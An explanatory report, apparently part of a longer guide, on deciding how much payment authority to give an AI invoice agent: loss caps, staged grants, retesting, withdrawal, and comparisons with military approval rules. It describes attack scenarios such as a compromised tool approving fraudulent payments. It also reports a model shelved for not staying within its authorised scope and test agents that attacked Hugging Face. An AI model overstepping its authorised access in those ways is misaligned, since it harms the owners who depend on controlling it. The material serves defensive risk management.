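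OpenAI says the November agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House accord. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the accord in September, and it includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR describes the accord's steps as voluntary and reports that outside evaluators have no uniform rules. A developer could therefore meet the promise with a narrow review by a firm it chooses.

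In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. The California act is binding but mainly requires developers to disclose what they do. The EU code is voluntary, although the AI Act behind it is binding.

None of these arrangements would give the invoice company's reviewer a right to see anything. The company can create that right in its contract with the vendor by making payment depend on the reviewer getting the code, a test copy and permission to report everything he finds to the owner. It should negotiate these terms before it signs, because a vendor that already has the company's money has less reason to agree.

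## Deciding how much authority to grant and when to withdraw it

After the reviewer reports, the company's owner must decide how much authority to grant the agent. She can grant all the authority requested in writing, grant less, require a person's approval for some actions, or refuse. She can also combine these choices, for example by letting the agent pay small invoices on its own while staff approve its emails.

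If the owner waited for proof that nothing could go wrong, she would never switch the agent on. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal written largely by US defence department staff, starts from the principle that nobody can show an AI system to be entirely free of risk. An approver has to judge whether the known remaining risks are acceptable, and allow for the chance that people have misunderstood them. The owner therefore needs to know how much the company could lose and how far she can trust that estimate.

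### Expected loss and maximum loss

Suppose the payment software's check on payees had a flaw that nobody had found, so that only the model's own resistance protected the company from the fraudster. The evaluator's 600 failed attacks are consistent with a success rate of at most 0.5% per attempt. With 200 attempts and a limit of $2,000 per payment, the expected loss is at most about

$$200 \times 0.005 \times 2{,}000 = 2{,}000 \text{ dollars}.$$

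The maximum loss doesn't depend on the success rate at all. The payment software stops at $10,000 a day, so if staff notice a theft within two working days, the thief can take no more than

$$2 \times 10{,}000 = 20{,}000 \text{ dollars}.$$

The second figure is ten times larger but much more reliable, because it is a maximum that doesn't depend on the assumptions behind the $2,000. Those assumptions are that the 600 trials are independent and that the fraudster attacks in the ways the evaluator did. If the correlation between repeats of the same attack is 0.5, the highest plausible success rate rises to 5.1% and the expected loss to about $20,000, before allowing for the daily limit. If the fraudster thinks of an attack the evaluator never tried, it might work every time.

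The maximum holds only if ordinary software outside the model enforces the daily limit and the agent has no other way to pay. It also depends on prompt detection, so staff can no longer wait 20 working days to reconcile the account. Each morning, a clerk needs to compare the previous day's payments with purchase orders and delivery records, and the agent must not be able to alter any of the records used.

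If the clerk checks carelessly, the maximum loss becomes only an average. With a 50% chance of spotting a continuing theft each morning, he would need two mornings on average, but 1 theft in 32 would get past five checks in a row, by which time $50,000 could be gone. The owner can test the clerk by having an approved supplier send a false bill and timing how long he takes to notice the payment. Even if he catches ten out of ten, his true miss rate could be as high as 26%, so the owner can rely on detection less than on the daily limit.

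### How weak evidence can support a small grant

Suppose paying an invoice by hand costs the company $10 in staff time, and ten of the 20 daily invoices are for less than $100 each and total less than $500. The owner could let the agent pay only those ten, with limits of $100 per payment and $500 a day.

The agent would then save $100 a day, and a thief could take at most $1,000 before staff noticed. Ten working days of savings would cover the largest possible theft. The company would therefore gain money as long as thefts happened less than once every two weeks, and the owner doesn't need 11,700 clean trials to believe they will be rarer than that. With its full authority, the agent would pay about 18 invoices a day and save $180. It would need 111 working days, or more than five months, to cover a theft of $20,000, so the owner needs better evidence before she grants that authority.

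She can also make payments easier to reverse by having the payment software hold each one until the next morning. Staff can then cancel it overnight, and the supplier still gets the money within the time the company requires.

This reasoning works only for losses the company can cap and afford. A firm with $15,000 in the bank could not survive a $20,000 theft, even if the agent would have paid for itself over several years. A spending limit also doesn't restrict how much an agent can disclose in a single email.

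### The decision on each property

| Property | Decision | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| P1: no payments to unapproved accounts | Grant, because the payment software enforces it | A test showing that the bank rejects a clerk's password entered from the agent's computer; a check that staff phone suppliers before changing their account details |
| P2: fewer than 1 wrong payment in 500 | Grant small payments only | A test on invoices the vendor has never seen |
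| P3: no disclosure of account data | Require approval for every email except fixed notices | A check that the notices and their timing reveal nothing about the account |
| P4: stops within one minute | Grant after timed tests | Stop commands timed with a full queue and with the agent not responding |

For P1, the owner requires staff logins to use the bank's security device before granting the agent even the least authority, because an agent that used a clerk's password would also bypass the $20,000 maximum.

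The agent narrowly failed the P2 test, with a possible error rate of 0.21% against a limit of 0.2%. The difference is about one extra wrong payment every two years. The owner could accept that, provided she records it as a decision to take more risk and not as a pass. A more serious concern is that the vendor may have already used some of the test invoices to set up the agent.

The evaluator therefore needs new invoices. A test of 1,500 invoices that allows no errors would take 75 working days, and one of 3,150 that allows two errors would take 158. If the agent's true error rate is 1 in 1,500, it would have only a 37% chance of passing the shorter test and a 65% chance of passing the longer one, so the owner chooses the longer test. During the test, the agent can record a decision on all 20 invoices each day while paying only the small ones.

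P3 gets the strictest treatment because nobody can take back a disclosure. The company hides the account balance from the agent, since the payment software can check that there is enough money. The agent may send fixed notices, such as "We have paid your invoice", which ordinary software fills in from the payment record. Every other email goes to a clerk as a draft, and the clerk reads the draft itself, not the agent's summary.

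A software rule separates the two kinds of email, so the agent cannot choose which ones a person sees. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) likewise recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. The US defence department applies selective approval to programming. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, its rules since September 2026 require a person to approve AI-generated changes to functions critical for security or safety.

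P4 needs someone to give the stop command. The company can avoid part of this problem by having the payment software refuse all payments outside office hours.

The owner refuses outright the vendor's offer to let the agent add new suppliers to the approved list, although this would save staff more time. P1 protects the company only because people decide which accounts are on the list. A fraudster who could persuade the agent to add his account would no longer need to break P1.

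A developer can withhold a model from release entirely. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI was both evaluator and authoriser, and it decided against its own product. Shelving a release keeps a model from customers, but it doesn't limit what the model can do inside the company. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests.

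### Widening the grant in stages

The owner can give the agent a little authority at first and write down what the company must see before each increase.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the company must see first | Largest theft in two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recommend | Say what it would pay, while staff make every payment | The live agent matches the tested one | Nothing through the agent |
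| 2. Small payments | Pay up to $100 at a time and $500 a day | Two weeks of sensible recommendations; the bank, stop and detection tests passed | $1,000 |
| 3. Full authority | Pay up to $2,000 at a time and $10,000 a day | The new P2 test passed; a fresh adaptive attack on the whole system, by a different team, with no theft | $20,000 |

In the first stage, staff should decide what to pay before they see the agent's recommendation. Otherwise they may copy its mistakes, and the comparison will make the agent look better than it is.

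The Australian guidance recommends a similar progression, in which operators use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's access and when to cut it back. The Australian agency wrote it with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

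One of their scenarios resembles the invoice agent's case. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with vendors, gives it broad access to financial systems, and reviews its permissions only at launch. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made each request. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates why the company should review the agent's permissions at every stage and compare its payments with outside records.

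The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this might exclude any agent that can move money. The company argues that a $100 payment to a known supplier is low-risk, and that a $500 daily limit keeps the risk low. This argument is weaker for a $2,000 payment, which is another reason to ask for more evidence before the third stage.

A clean second stage, like any trial on real invoices, is good evidence about P2 but very weak evidence about attacks. Suppose the owner thinks the agent is equally likely to be strong, and resist every fraudster, or weak, and give in to any of them. She also thinks there is a 5% chance that a fraudster will try during the second stage. A strong agent is certain to finish the stage without a theft, but a weak one has a 95% chance of doing so too. After a clean record, the probability that the agent is strong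 is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.51.$$

Months without a theft have raised her confidence in the agent from 50% to 51%. She would have learned far more from one competent attack by the evaluator, because a weak agent would have failed it.

Raising the limits can also make an attack more likely. Few fraudsters would spend three weeks preparing to steal $1,000, but more might do so for $20,000, and a patient one could wait until the company raised the limits. The third stage therefore requires a new attack test, no matter how well the second has gone.

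### When to retest and when to withdraw

An AI system should keep its authority only while the evidence for granting it still holds. Kapusta and colleagues recommend repeating the checks on a system at regular intervals and after particular events. The company needs to list those events in advance, because people who have come to depend on the system will find reasons to keep it running.

| Event | Immediate response | What to test again |
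|---|---|---|
| New model or changed instructions | Return to recommendations only | P2, P3 and the attacks on the agent; the tests of the payment software still stand |
| New tool | Keep it disconnected | Every route to the bank, and what the agent could do by combining the new tool with the old ones |
| New permission or higher limit | Keep the old one | The maximum loss and the tests for the next stage |
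| Newly published attack | Try it on the copy within a day, and stop the agent if it works | Variations on the attack in all scenarios |
| Any breach of P1, P3 or P4 | Stop the agent | Everything that relied on the assumption that failed |
| Three months without any of these | Carry on | A sample of all the tests, in case something changed unnoticed |

P2 needs a different trigger because it allows some wrong payments. An agent at the limit of 1 in 500 would average one wrong payment per block of 500, and would make four or more in only about 2% of blocks. An agent five times worse would make at least four in about 73% of blocks. Four wrong payments in any block of 500 is therefore a reasonable point to stop and investigate. Staff should investigate sooner if several errors arrive together, since one fault may have caused them all.

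The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that software automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly. The company's payment software could do this by dropping the agent to the $500 limit whenever it asks to pay an unapproved account. An honest mistake would then take up some staff time, and a fraudster who had started to influence the agent would have access to much less money.

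Any member of finance staff may stop the agent, but only the owner may restart it, after reading a written explanation of what went wrong. After stopping it, staff have to cancel queued payments, disable the agent's access, and check every payment it has made since they last knew it was working properly. They also have to be able to pay 20 invoices a day by hand. If they have forgotten how, or the company has assigned them other work, the owner will hesitate to withdraw the agent when she should.

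### How the US military approves autonomous weapons

Since 2012, the US military has had a formal procedure for a far more serious grant of authority: allowing weapons to select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires testing to provide sufficient confidence that such a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

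Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. At the first review, they check that there are plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. At the second, they check the testing itself. This process resembles declaring a threat model in advance, because people have to say how they will test the weapon before they know how well it performs.

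A modified version of an approved system needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. For the invoice agent, a new kind of fraud would count as a new countermeasure.

The owner can copy this procedure more easily than its standards. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient confidence". It also requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that phrase has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Some weapons don't need the senior review, including certain supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities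 or to AI systems that aren't weapons.

Just Security also gives an example of granting a system less authority than it could use. Anduril, a defence company, makes Altius drones that can carry out an entire mission by themselves. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator still had to make the final decision to attack.

The directive may soon change, or may have changed already. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks this could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). The update was still pending when Just Security's article appeared in July, and the deadline fell on 3 September. Anyone relying on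 the 2023 requirements should check whether a later version has kept them.

### The cost of delay

Strict conditions can delay the use of a useful system, and the delay has a cost that nobody records as a loss. If the owner granted the agent no authority until it had passed the 158-day P2 test, the company would forgo about $28,000 in savings, which is more than the largest theft it is trying to prevent.

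Delay can do much more harm in defence. In September 2026, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum to speed up approval of systems that protect troops and bases against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

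The usual reply is that an authoriser can grant limited authority now and widen it as evidence grows. Hegseth's memorandum relies on this idea by directing officials to give interim, conditional or time-limited approval when testing points to a low or manageable risk, while the remaining paperwork continues. The department's announcement, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the services won't repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves time while avoiding reliance on outdated evidence.

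Clear conditions can also make approval faster. Kapusta and colleagues partly blame the US military's slow adoption of AI on uncertainty about what developers have to show. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 added a flow chart and a working group, and turned a vague review into a usable procedure without major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

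For the invoice company, starting small payments after two weeks reduces the cost of waiting from about $28,000 to under $14,000. The owner may still reasonably decide that a shorter P2 test is worth the higher chance of failing it. The reply is weaker where a limited version would be useless or where a single action could do irreversible harm, as with a system that shoots down drones, because a missile launch can't be scaled down or reversed.

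Temporary approvals can also become permanent because nobody reviews them. The owner can prevent this by giving each stage an end date in the payment software. If nobody has renewed the approval by then, the agent goes back to making recommendations.
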